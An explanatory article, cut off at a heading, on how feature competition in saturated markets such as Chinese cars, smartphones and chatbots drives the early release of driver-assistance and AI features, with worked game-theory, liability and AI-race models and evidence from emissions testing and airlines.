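# Feature competition in saturated consumer markets and the early release of AI products

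## What do "saturated market", "feature competition" and "premature deployment" mean?

In feature competition, firms compete by adding functions to a product without raising its price. This tends to happen where rival products are similar and few people are still buying for the first time. Since about 2023, the added function has often been artificial intelligence (AI) software that steers a car along a route, operates a phone or answers questions in ordinary language. Carmakers in China, phone makers worldwide and the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have competed in this way, and critics accuse some of them of selling AI before it was ready. People use "saturated", "commoditized" and "premature" loosely, so these terms need clear definitions before that accusation can be tested.

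### Saturation and commoditization

A saturated market has few first-time buyers left, so a firm gains sales mostly by taking them from rivals. A commoditized product is so similar to its rivals that buyers choose mainly on price. The two conditions often occur together, but either can occur alone. The market for desktop operating systems is saturated but not commoditized. Almost everyone who wants a computer has one, but Windows and macOS run different programs and switching between them is inconvenient. In the 2010s, solar panels from different factories were close to interchangeable, but demand was still growing fast.

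In a saturated market, there are no new customers, so a firm can gain customers only by taking them from its rivals. When a market is commoditized, firms sell similar products, and a firm has two ways to attract customers: it can cut its price, or it can add a feature that its rivals lack, which helps only until they copy it.

The share of buyers who are new to the product is a better measure of saturation than falling sales, though good figures for it are scarce. Falling sales alone are not evidence of saturation, since a tax change can make sales collapse in an unsaturated market. Sales in a saturated market can also hold steady for decades as buyers replace old products.

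### Cars in China

Chinese car sales fell steeply in 2026. Retail sales in November were 1.693 million, 24% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Passenger Car Association figures published in early December in 钛媒体's *乘联分会：11月1-30日全国乘用车市场零售169.3万辆，同比下降24%*. Sales for the first eleven months were 16.671 million, down 22%. The association expects 18.5 million for the whole year. According to 傲然 (2026), in *一年少卖524万辆？*, that would take the market back to its size in 2014 or 2015.

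Many in the industry blame saturation. The trade outlet Gasgoo used the word in October, in *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026). *日推3.6款新车，月销过千辆不足六成，中国家庭的买车欲望去哪了？* (杨, 王 and 宋, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey had concluded in May that the market now depends on existing owners. The newspaper article *从“买”到“用”，探析汽车消费的深层变革* (中国改革报, 2026) also describes fewer first-time buyers and more careful replacement buyers.

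Cui Dongshu, who speaks for the association, disagrees. He attributes the slump to causes that could reverse: the end of a tax exemption that had pulled purchases of electric cars forward into 2025, high oil prices, weak consumer confidence, and an AI boom that has raised the price of memory chips and copper. In 证券时报's *崔东树：国内乘用车需求远未见顶 长期市场仍具备巨大增长空间* (2026), he argues that demand is far from its peak, with many first-time buyers still to come in smaller counties. Low car ownership supports his argument, at only 254 cars per thousand people according to 新浪汽车's *崔东树：2026年9月乘用车市场价格段跟踪* (2026). His association's forecasts for 2026 are less convincing. In April it predicted a fall of about 1% for the year, which it revised to 11% in June and 22% by the end of October.

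The most direct figure comes from a weak source, an investor site's summary of a broker's report. 中财网's *乘用车内需或已触底 换购需求支撑2100万稳态* (2026) puts replacement buyers at 65% of demand, rising to 71% by 2030. If that is roughly right, about a third of demand still comes from people who are not replacing a car, so the market is close to saturated but not fully, and is probably closer in the big cities. The cause of the decline hardly matters to a carmaker with a sales target to meet this year, because in a market that has shrunk by a fifth, any growth at home has to come from competitors' sales. The cause does affect how long the pressure lasts, and if Cui is right, some of it should ease when sales recover.

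Cars within a price class are increasingly alike. Carmakers launched 129 new models in the first ten months of 2026, or 419 counting facelifts and changes of equipment, and Cui complained that many launches only added equipment or adjusted specifications. In a June survey of dealers that 傲然 cites, 37% of respondents said customers were comparing prices more. Profits are low, as one would expect in such a market. 杨 and colleagues put the average margin on making cars at 1.5% in the first half of the year, or about 3,000 yuan on a car that sells for 200,000. Cars in different price classes are less alike. In September the average car from a domestic brand cost 127,000 yuan and the average luxury car 338,000, and buyers don't choose between those two mainly on price.

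Feature competition is easy to find here. Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026) describes carmakers hiding discounts in cheap loans, insurance subsidies and free upgrades. Zeekr, for instance, added a free audio system valued at 60,000 yuan to every version of its 009. BYD's decision in February 2025 to fit driver assistance across most of its range without raising prices is another example. Adding equipment and raising the price to match is not feature competition, though the broker's report found carmakers turning to that too as their costs rose.

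### Smartphones

Phone sales have fallen about as sharply. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 255.3 million phones shipped worldwide in the third quarter, 22% fewer than a year before and the steepest fall the research firm has recorded for any quarter. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* gives the count by IDC's competitor Omdia, which was 254.7 million, a 20% fall. This slump also has its own cause, a rise in memory costs of about 350% in a year, and IDC expects no recovery before 2028.

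The better evidence of saturation is how long people keep their phones. *Smartphone Replacement Cycle Hits 4 Years in 2026* (Shabeer, 2026) reports figures from the device insurer Assurant showing that phones traded in during the second quarter of 2026 were 3.96 years old on average. The average for iPhones passed four years for the first time. *The average smartphone lifespan has jumped 10% year-over-year, reaching 32 months* (Sellers, 2026) gives a much lower figure, from a Reviews.org report on US consumers. The two figures aren't interchangeable, because Assurant measures the age of traded-in phones, which can have had more than one owner. Higher prices explain some of the delay in replacing phones, but TechRadar's *Smartphone shipments have dropped to a 14-year low* cites a finding that, apart from the memory shortage, owners are keeping phones longer than analysts had estimated.

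Phones are less of a commodity than their reputation suggests. Cerejo (2026), in *I’ve reviewed smartphones for 10 years. Don't waste your money upgrading*, complains of higher prices, "minor hardware upgrades" and hardly any innovation. That is one reviewer's opinion, and it compares this year's phone with last year's more than it compares brands. Third-quarter shipments varied widely by brand. Apple's held steady and Samsung's fell 5%, while Xiaomi's fell 29% and OPPO's 39%. If buyers chose mainly on price, the expensive brands should not have done best. Supply is part of the reason, since large firms have secured memory and cheap phones have little margin to absorb its cost. Even so, someone with years of purchases and messages on an iPhone does not treat a cheaper Android phone as interchangeable with it.

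### Chatbots

Chatbots differ from both because they are still gaining new users in very large numbers. OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users on June 3, 2026, and Google's Gemini app did so by August 11, up from about 400 million in May 2025 (林, 2026, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*). These totals include people who opened the app only once in a month. Weekly figures are a better measure of habit, and they are rising too. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a newsletter article, gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, 200 million more than two months before.

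At the same time, the products have become easier to swap. Switching to another chatbot takes little effort, and the main services all have free versions. Prices for developers have fallen sharply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $2.50 for the newer GPT-4o by the end of 2024. Market shares also move quickly. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Gemini's share of visits to AI chat sites rose from 13.6% to 24.2% and that of Anthropic's Claude from 2.3% to 11.5%, according to the firm Similarweb, whose count excludes phone apps. These gains are only suggestive evidence of switching, because a share can also rise by attracting newcomers. Google also builds Gemini into Android, Chrome and its search engine, so some of its users never chose it over a rival.

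In an unsaturated market, a product can lose share and still gain users, as ChatGPT did. Its share of the market for assistant apps fell below half for the first time at the end of May, but within days it had a billion monthly users. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) links the decline to consumers choosing Gemini. A carmaker that lost share in China in 2026 did not have a growing market to offset the loss.

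Chatbots are therefore a useful test of whether early release requires a saturated market. If their makers released products too early while many new users were still arriving, then it does not. Something else would have to explain the early releases, perhaps that the products were so similar, or that companies were racing to sign up new users before their rivals did.

### Who has to watch the road

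Much of the evidence on cars depends on a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may sound warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At all three levels the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible, so Level 2 counts as driver assistance. Navigation-assisted driving, or NOA, is still Level 2. The car follows a route on highways or in cities, changing lanes and taking ramps, while the driver supervises. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the car does all the driving under set conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car needs no standby driver within its set conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

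The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the driver's job completely, but a driver may not notice because the wheel turns by itself at both levels. 傲然 quotes the president of the carmaker SAIC as saying that about 80% of new cars in China had Level 2 or above by mid-2026. That figure is a penetration rate, the share of new cars sold with the feature installed. It differs from the usage rate, which is how much drivers use the feature.

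### Premature deployment

Premature deployment is the release of a product to the public before it reliably and safely does what its seller has led buyers to expect. Because the definition depends on buyers' expectations, the same software can be premature under one description and acceptable under another. A system that keeps a car in its lane on a clear highway may be acceptable if sold as lane-keeping but premature if sold as a replacement for the driver. The definition includes safety because a "beta" label lowers what the buyer expects but does not protect a pedestrian who never saw it.

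Outsiders can rarely inspect a product's readiness directly. They can look for four signs, none of them conclusive alone.

The strongest evidence of premature deployment is that the maker had not finished its own testing, or that managers overruled testers who warned against release. Such evidence bears on what the firm knew at the time. It is also the hardest to find, because the documents usually become public only through leaks, lawsuits or official investigations, so its absence is only weak evidence that the product was ready.

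Another sign of premature deployment is that the product performed worse in use than the firm claimed when selling it. Judging this requires a specific claim that an independent tester can check, such as "handles city junctions" rather than "intelligent".

Adding basic safeguards only after release also counts against a firm. If a system depends on the driver looking ahead, a camera that checks this is a basic safeguard, and the maker could have known that before release. A later fix for a misuse that nobody had foreseen is much weaker evidence. Hindsight makes this hard to judge, because most safeguards look basic after an accident.

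Finally, the firm or a regulator may withdraw, disable or recall the feature. These events are public and dated, so they are easy to count, but their number also depends on how strict the regulator is. A country with few recalls may have good products or a lax regulator. A maker can also use over-the-air updates, which are software changes sent remotely to products already sold, to remove or rewrite a feature overnight without much notice, and a car recall may not require a visit to a garage.

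Harm is not one of these signs because mature products also cause it. Tyres still burst and brakes still wear out after a century of refinement. The number of people hurt also depends heavily on how many use the product. If ten million cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a year with a system that causes one death per billion kilometres, a hundred people will die each year. If a rival puts a system ten times as dangerous into a thousand cars driven the same distance, it should expect 0.1 deaths a year and will most likely record none. Comparing death counts would make the more dangerous system look safer. Similarly, a chatbot failure that affects one user in a million each week would affect 1,200 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Harm is a good reason to look for the four signs, and a rate of harm well above that of the alternative is better evidence than any count.

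Early release also differs from early advertising. Apple advertised a more capable version of its assistant Siri before it could deliver it, then delayed the release. Such advertising may mislead people into buying a phone, but the unfinished software cannot injure them because they don't have it. A firm that releases an unfinished feature exposes users to its faults, even if it advertised the feature modestly. Some firms do both, and overstated advertising makes an early release more dangerous when it persuades drivers to stop watching the road. A feature that is neither advertised nor released too early may still go almost unused, in which case the buyer has mostly lost money.

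## Why would a firm release a feature before it is ready?

A firm may release an unready feature even when its managers know about the faults and would rather wait. It is enough that buyers reward the release and other people bear most of the damage. An example with two firms and invented numbers shows how this works.

### Two firms and an unfinished feature

Carmakers A and B sell to the same buyers, and each earns 100 a year. Both have a driver-assistance feature that needs another year of testing, and each must decide whether to release it now or wait. The decision depends on three quantities:

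- G is the sales gain from early release, the profit that a firm takes from its rival if it alone has the feature. Here G = 60.
- H is the expected harm from one firm's release, to its customers and to everyone else. Here H = 200.
- s is the share of that harm that the firm pays for, in compensation or repairs for example. Here s = 0.1, so a release costs the firm sH = 20.

If A releases alone, it earns 100 + 60 − 20 = 140 and B earns 40. If both release, neither takes buyers from the other, and each earns 100 − 20 = 80. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

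| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 100, 100 | 40, 140 |
| A releases | 140, 40 | 80, 80 |

If B waits, A earns 140 by releasing and 100 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 80 by releasing and 40 by waiting. Releasing is better by 40 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice. Both therefore release and earn 80, although each would have earned 100 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The advantage of releasing is always G − sH, so a firm releases early whenever G > sH.

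The two releases cause 400 of expected harm, of which the firms bear 40 and drivers, passengers and pedestrians bear 360. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of risks from general-purpose AI, calls this kind of gap a market failure, because much of the harm falls on people other than the developer. It also describes how G encourages early release, since a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

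The condition predicts when a firm will release early, not when it should. The example leaves out whatever buyers gain from having the feature a year sooner. If that gain exceeded 200 per firm, early release would do more good than harm overall, although the people harmed might not be the ones who benefited.

The example also assumes a saturated market. Suppose instead that the 60 comes from first-time buyers, whom the firms split if both release. Each firm then earns 100 + 30 − 20 = 110 when both release, which is more than the 100 it would earn by waiting. The firms still release early, but now they gain from it. Early release therefore doesn't require a saturated market. Saturation determines whether the firms end up worse off, and so whether they have any reason to want a rule that stops them both.

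### Changing one number at a time

Suppose a regulator bans product names and claims that make driver assistance sound like self-driving, and this reduces G to 15. A firm that releases alone now earns 100 + 15 − 20 = 95, so both firms wait. A weaker rule that reduced G only to 25 would change the advertisements but not the release date. Honest advertising might also lower H, if drivers who understand the system watch the road more closely.

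Tougher liability raises s. At s = 0.35, the firm expects to pay 70 for a release that gains it 60, so waiting is better whatever the rival does. The threshold is s = G/H = 0.3. Below it, tougher liability gives victims more compensation but doesn't delay the release. At s = 0.25, both firms still release, and each earns 50 instead of 80. Tougher liability would also give the firms more reason to make the feature safer, but the example leaves this out by holding H fixed.

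Testing can lower H if it finds faults and the firm fixes them. If H falls from 200 to 100, both firms still release, each earns 90, and total harm halves from 400 to 200, so the product is safer and arrives no later. A lower H can even bring a release forward, since a firm with s = 0.35 would hold back a feature with H = 200 but release one with H = 100. This is not an argument against testing, because people should want the safer feature released first.

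A rule that forbids release until the feature passes a test makes both firms wait, and each earns 100, which is 20 more than without the rule. A carmaker could sincerely support such a rule for the whole industry while refusing to wait on its own, because a firm that waits alone earns 40. A voluntary pact would also earn each firm 100, but either could earn 40 more by breaking it. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work over time.

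### Do thin margins make early release more likely?

Profit margins make no difference to the incentive to release early in the example, though people often blame early release on thin margins. If each firm starts from 10 instead of 100, releasing alone brings 10 + 60 − 20 = 50 and waiting brings 10, so the advantage of releasing is still 40. The starting profit appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

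Thin margins could even weaken the temptation to release early, because G is measured in profit rather than cars sold. A thousand extra buyers are worth 3 million yuan to a firm that makes 3,000 yuan on each car, and 30 million to one that makes 30,000. The difference is smaller in practice, because average margins are calculated after subtracting the cost of the factory. A firm with idle production lines has already paid for its factory, so one more sale can earn it much more than the average.

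Margins can still matter in two ways that the example leaves out. One is reputation. When buyers can't judge quality before they pay, a firm can make a quick gain by selling poor work at the price of good work, but the fear of losing future customers can hold it back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model this under conditions that favour the buyer. Every buyer learns of any cheating by the next period and never again trusts that firm with a product that they can't check in advance. Even so, firms always cheat at the perfectly competitive price, because it only just covers the cost of good work and the future sales they would lose bring in no profit. Firms stay honest only if the price is high enough that the profits they would lose later exceed what they can gain now by cheating.

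Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium has to be. Let c be the cost of a good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product that a firm may sell, and r the interest rate over the time buyers take to learn the truth. A firm that cheats once and leaves the market makes p − c₀. A firm that stays honest makes p − c in every period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times p − c today. Honesty pays if the price p is at least

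p = c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose good driver-assistance software costs 100 per car, the worst legal version costs 80, and the interest rate is 5% a year. If buyers learn the truth within a year, a premium of 1 is enough to deter cheating. If they need ten years, the premium must be about 12.6. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of finding out each year, it must be 10. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of quality that buyers find hard to judge even after purchase. Driver assistance fits well, since most owners never meet the rare situation in which it fails. A minimum quality standard reduces the premium because it leaves less to gain from cheating. If the worst legal version cost 90, the premium of 1 would fall to 0.5.

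When its reputation is at stake, a firm releases early only if G > sH + R, where R is the expected loss of future business. At 5% interest, a firm that earns a premium of 5 a year would lose 100 if its buyers left for good. If there is a 50% chance of that, R is 50. With G at 60 and sH at 20, the firm waits, because 60 is less than 70. If a price war cut the premium to 1 a year, R would fall to 10 and the firm would release early, because 60 is more than 30.

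A firm with a thin accounting margin may still have a lot to lose, however. In Klein and Leffler's model, the potential loss depends on the gap between the price and the costs that the firm could recover by closing down. A carmaker can't resell a specialised factory or years of brand advertising for what it paid, so this gap may be large even in a year when it barely breaks even. The reputation argument is strongest for a firm that has invested little and can leave the market cheaply.

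Margins also matter because of bankruptcy. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a firm ignores any liability above what it owns. To a firm with $30,000 in assets, a $100,000 liability is no worse than a $30,000 one. In the worked example, H = 200 could mean a 1% chance of an accident costing 20,000. A firm with assets of 2,000 can lose at most 2,000, so it expects to pay 20. Its effective s is therefore 20/200, or 0.1, even if the law makes it liable for everything. It would need assets of more than 6,000 to pass the tipping point of 0.3. Years of thin profits can lower s without any change in the law, because they leave a firm with fewer assets.

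A firm's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that the negligence rule gives a firm with few assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care lets it escape liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. Insurance is a less reliable remedy. If the firm with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 loss, 70% of its premium would pay for damage it would never have had to cover itself, so it may choose not to buy. If it does buy, and the insurer can't see how careful it is, it may take less care than before. A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) found that this discourages firms that couldn't pay for the harm from taking the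 risk too often, but has a drawback for some firms whose assets fall short.

Neither argument fits the largest firms well. Apple and Google have strong brands and enough money to pay for most harms that a phone feature could cause. If they release a feature early, a large G or legal responsibility for only a small share of the harm is a more likely reason than a lack of money.

### What buyers cannot see, and what they will not use

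If B's feature is unfinished, a careful firm A may not win buyers by telling them so, even when advertising is free. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. The hotel advertises it at $80 and makes up the difference with $20 of extras, such as parking and phone calls, which many guests don't think about when they book. An honest rival charges $100, includes the extras and warns travellers about the other hotel's charges. Travellers who hear the warning take the $80 room and avoid the extras, at an inconvenience worth $10. Their total cost is $90, less than the honest hotel's $100, so the honest hotel gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". They also cite a finding that only 3% of printer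 owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the printer, although ink costs ten times as much as the printer over its life.

The model is about prices, but the same logic can apply to a free feature that doesn't work well. Suppose B adds unfinished driver assistance at no charge, while A spends money on testing and charges for its system. If A warns buyers that B's system is unreliable, they can still buy B's car and leave the system switched off. A then gains nothing from the money it spent on testing and on the warning. The comparison doesn't hold for people who can't opt out, such as pedestrians. It also depends on many buyers never asking about what a seller hides. Gabaix and Laibson note that fully rational buyers would assume the worst about anything a seller hides, and sellers would then have to disclose it.

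Buyers also choose more features than they end up wanting. In *Feature Fatigue* (2005), Thompson, Hamilton and Roland Rust found that people give more weight to what a product can do before they use it, and to how easy it is to use afterwards. In one of their studies, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, participants at first leaned towards a video player with 21 features rather than one with seven. A firm that chooses the number of features to maximise first purchases will therefore add too many, and may earn less from each customer over time. Annoyed owners return the product, buy from someone else next time and complain to other people, according to CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue*. The research took place in a behavioural laboratory, though, and car buyers spend longer deciding and usually get a test drive.

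This gap between buying and using matters for the early-release condition because G depends on how many people buy the product for the feature, while H depends on how many use it. If only a quarter of the owners in the worked example switch the feature on, H falls from 200 to 50 and G stays at 60. The tipping point for s then rises from 0.3 to 1.2, so even a firm that paid for all the harm would still release early. Features that sell well but are rarely used therefore cost a firm the least to release early, and they also do the least harm.

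### Races to build AI

In the worked example, the firm that comes second still has a business, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A team therefore doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

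Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is better for it than a rival's win by e times the safety level. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance at a safety level of μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

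1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and zero otherwise.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The race is more dangerous when each team knows its own capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. Adding competitors doesn't always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

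In this model, every team suffers the full disaster, yet teams still cut safety whenever enmity is high enough relative to μ. So making developers share the harm would not by itself end such a race. The assumptions fit a contest over a single decisive invention better than rivalry over phone features, where a firm that loses one round can release an update the next month. The model also leaves out liability and regulators.

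*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and do not race if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest, but their model covers a single race. Firms that hold back over many periods presumably need to see that their rival is holding back too. The same paper cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

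*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain instead of a race. One company provides an AI model, and other companies pay for access and compete with the products they build on it. The nature of that competition strongly affects how much the companies invest in safety. A required minimum level of safety raises this investment, but a strict minimum cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the model provider out of the market. These results come from a mathematical model, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that any claim that competition affects evaluation or the timing of deployment needs evidence from the setting in question.

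### When rivalry makes products better

Firms in the worked example can only release or wait, but real firms can also try to finish the feature first. If buyers could tell a finished feature from an unfinished one, the unfinished one might gain its maker 15 and the finished one 60. Competition would then push both firms to do the testing. Much of the disagreement about competition and safety is over whether buyers can tell the difference.

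Competition encourages innovation up to a point. In *Competition and Innovation* (2002; journal version 2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared the competition British firms faced with the patents they obtained in the United States. Innovation rose with competition and then fell, forming an upside-down U. Firms that are level with each other innovate to get ahead, while those far behind see less reward in catching up and may give up. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were at similar technological levels. However, patents measure invention rather than whether a product is ready to sell.

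There is also evidence that competition discourages misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in the market afterward, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition, presumably because customers could buy elsewhere. This supports the argument from reputation, if customers find out about the misconduct.

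Early release can also produce data that improves the product. Suppose that releasing now causes 200 units of harm but reveals faults that would otherwise have caused 50 units a year for six years. The release prevents 300 units of harm, so it is the safer choice. But if trained test drivers could have found two-thirds of those faults before release, the public release prevents only 100 units, which doesn't justify causing 200. A firm that relies on this argument should be able to name the faults that only ordinary customers could have revealed.

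Airlines provide some evidence that experience improves safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that an extra 2.5 billion miles of flying was associated with 63% fewer reported safety incidents between 1981 and 1986. Experience had no clear effect on the total number of accidents, although fatal accidents did fall. Airlines also gain this experience under close federal supervision.

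### Evidence from vehicle inspection and airlines

The clearest evidence that competition can lower safety standards comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, and many customers mainly want to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They compared pass rates by the number of rivals each facility had within 0.2 miles, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the area and year.

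Each extra rival raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means that about one in a hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had the largest effect, roughly three times the average. Garages had a reason to be lenient, because an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year.

Crowded areas differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence that competition raises pass rates. Three comparisons strengthen the evidence. Facilities that tested only their own fleets had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not raise their pass rates. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had no significant effect on their cars' results either. The most useful comparison uses a change in the test. A mechanic can hide a fault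 by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished its checks. Cars from 2000 or earlier could take the test with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points but had almost no effect on the newer ones, whose test was harder to fake.

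New garages reacted most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 points at established garages and by a further 0.22 points at garages in their first year. About 40% of new garages closed within a year, and many therefore needed customers quickly. With no rival nearby, however, new garages were stricter than established ones.

This market resembles the worked example with s close to zero, since the pollution from a wrongly passed car falls on everyone else. It differs from car sales because its customers wanted the lenient test, whereas few people want driver assistance that fails. Bennett and colleagues' result therefore applies most directly to harm to third parties, and to private laboratories that depend on business from the firms whose products they test.

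Evidence on thin margins comes from Rose's main analysis of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents in the next, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with borderline statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which makes it unlikely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

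The link between low profit and accidents was strongest in small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect in large ones. The difference was sharper in reports of less serious incidents, where an extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines but more at large ones, possibly because safety-conscious airlines report more of what goes wrong. Rose suggests that size may matter because regulators watch large airlines more closely or because large airlines can raise money more easily. Her data can't separate the effects of reputation, limited liability and a shortage of cash for investment. They also show no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes and competition increased. In this study, low profit went with more accidents, but stronger competition did not.

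A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 complicates the link with profit. According to BYU, where the research took place, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. The riskiest airlines were those close to their target, where a small saving could determine whether they met it. If the same is true of carmakers, the firm most tempted to release early may be one a few thousand cars short of its sales target rather than the one nearest to bankruptcy.

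## How did China's car price war make driver assistance standard equipment?

China's carmakers first cut prices, then started giving away equipment they had previously charged for. In February 2025 BYD, the country's largest carmaker, added navigation-assisted driving to its cheap cars without raising their prices, and its competitors had to decide whether to match it.

### From price cuts to free features

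Tesla cut its prices in China in January 2023, and other carmakers followed. By August, Fortune was reporting that Tesla had restarted its price war. In October, Tesla offered a revamped Model Y in China at the old price, so the price war already included some feature competition. BYD opened the next round of cuts in 2024, according to Zhou's *BYD pushes high-level ADAS mainstream in affordable EVs* (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems).

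BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, was an unlikely champion of driver assistance. On the eve of the 2023 Shanghai motor show, he called claims of autonomous driving "nonsense" and "hokum", according to Flanders-China's *BYD and Huawei leaders spar*. He said autonomous driving was really a higher standard of assisted driving, and compared the industry's obsession with it to the emperor's new clothes.

BYD was working on smart driving anyway. About a month after Wang first made the emperor's-clothes remark, vice president Li Ke told investors privately that the company had 5,000 people on it, according to Zhou's *BYD invests in autonomous driving*. She said BYD had nothing worthwhile yet but planned to create something new within two or three years. The launch came a little under two years later, so it was less of a reversal than it looked. The new system was also still Level 2, or assisted driving.

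### BYD's launch in February 2025

On February 10, 2025, BYD announced 21 models with a driver-assistance system called God's Eye, at the same prices as the previous versions. The cheapest was the Seagull, a small electric car priced at 69,800 yuan. According to TechNode, the system would be standard on every BYD above 100,000 yuan and on most of the cheaper ones. Until then, BYD had offered assisted driving only in cars that cost more than $30,000 (Lim, 2025, *BYD expands 'God's Eye' intelligent driving into its entry level cars*).

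God's Eye came in three versions. The two more expensive ones used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

| Version | Main sensors | Cars | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPilot 600 | Three lidars | Yangwang, BYD's luxury brand | NOA on highways and in cities |
| DiPilot 300 | One or two lidars | Denza and some BYD models | NOA on highways and in cities |
| DiPilot 100 | Cameras, no lidar | Most BYD cars under 200,000 yuan | Highway NOA and parking; BYD promised city driving on fixed commuting routes by the end of 2025 |

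Cars under 200,000 yuan made up over 90% of BYD's sales, so most of its customers would get the cheapest version. That version was still a large improvement on the adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping that such cars usually had. Drivers still had to watch the road at all times, but Wang said they could go more than 1,000 kilometres on Chinese highways without giving any input.

Analysts at the broker Citic Securities had expected BYD to charge 3,000 yuan extra for driver assistance and to leave it out of cars priced below 150,000 yuan. At 2026 margins, 3,000 yuan is about the average profit on a 200,000-yuan car, so few competitors could have absorbed that cost for long. Tesla was then charging 64,000 yuan for its driving software in China, on cars starting at 227,500 yuan.

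The next day Li Auto's shares fell 6% in Hong Kong, Xpeng's 9% and Geely's 10%. Investors evidently expected BYD's rivals to lose from the launch, but it is less clear that they expected BYD to gain. BYD's shares rose more than 4% to a record that day but closed slightly down, although Zhou reports that the strategy had earlier added 82.2 billion yuan to the company's market value in a single day. Losses for rivals with little gain for BYD would be consistent with every carmaker copying the feature and none being able to charge for it, but share prices over a day or two are weak evidence.

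Zhou reports that BYD took 130 days to get from approving the project in mid-September to passing internal quality validation in early February, faster than the company had expected, and that bonuses encouraged staff to work overtime. BYD held the launch event immediately afterwards. The system passed BYD's own checks, and the engineers could presumably build on work done since 2023, so the speed does not show that testing was unfinished. But 130 days is a short time in which to encounter the rare situations where driver assistance fails, and such a tight schedule leaves little time to respond to a bad test result.

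### How rivals and suppliers responded

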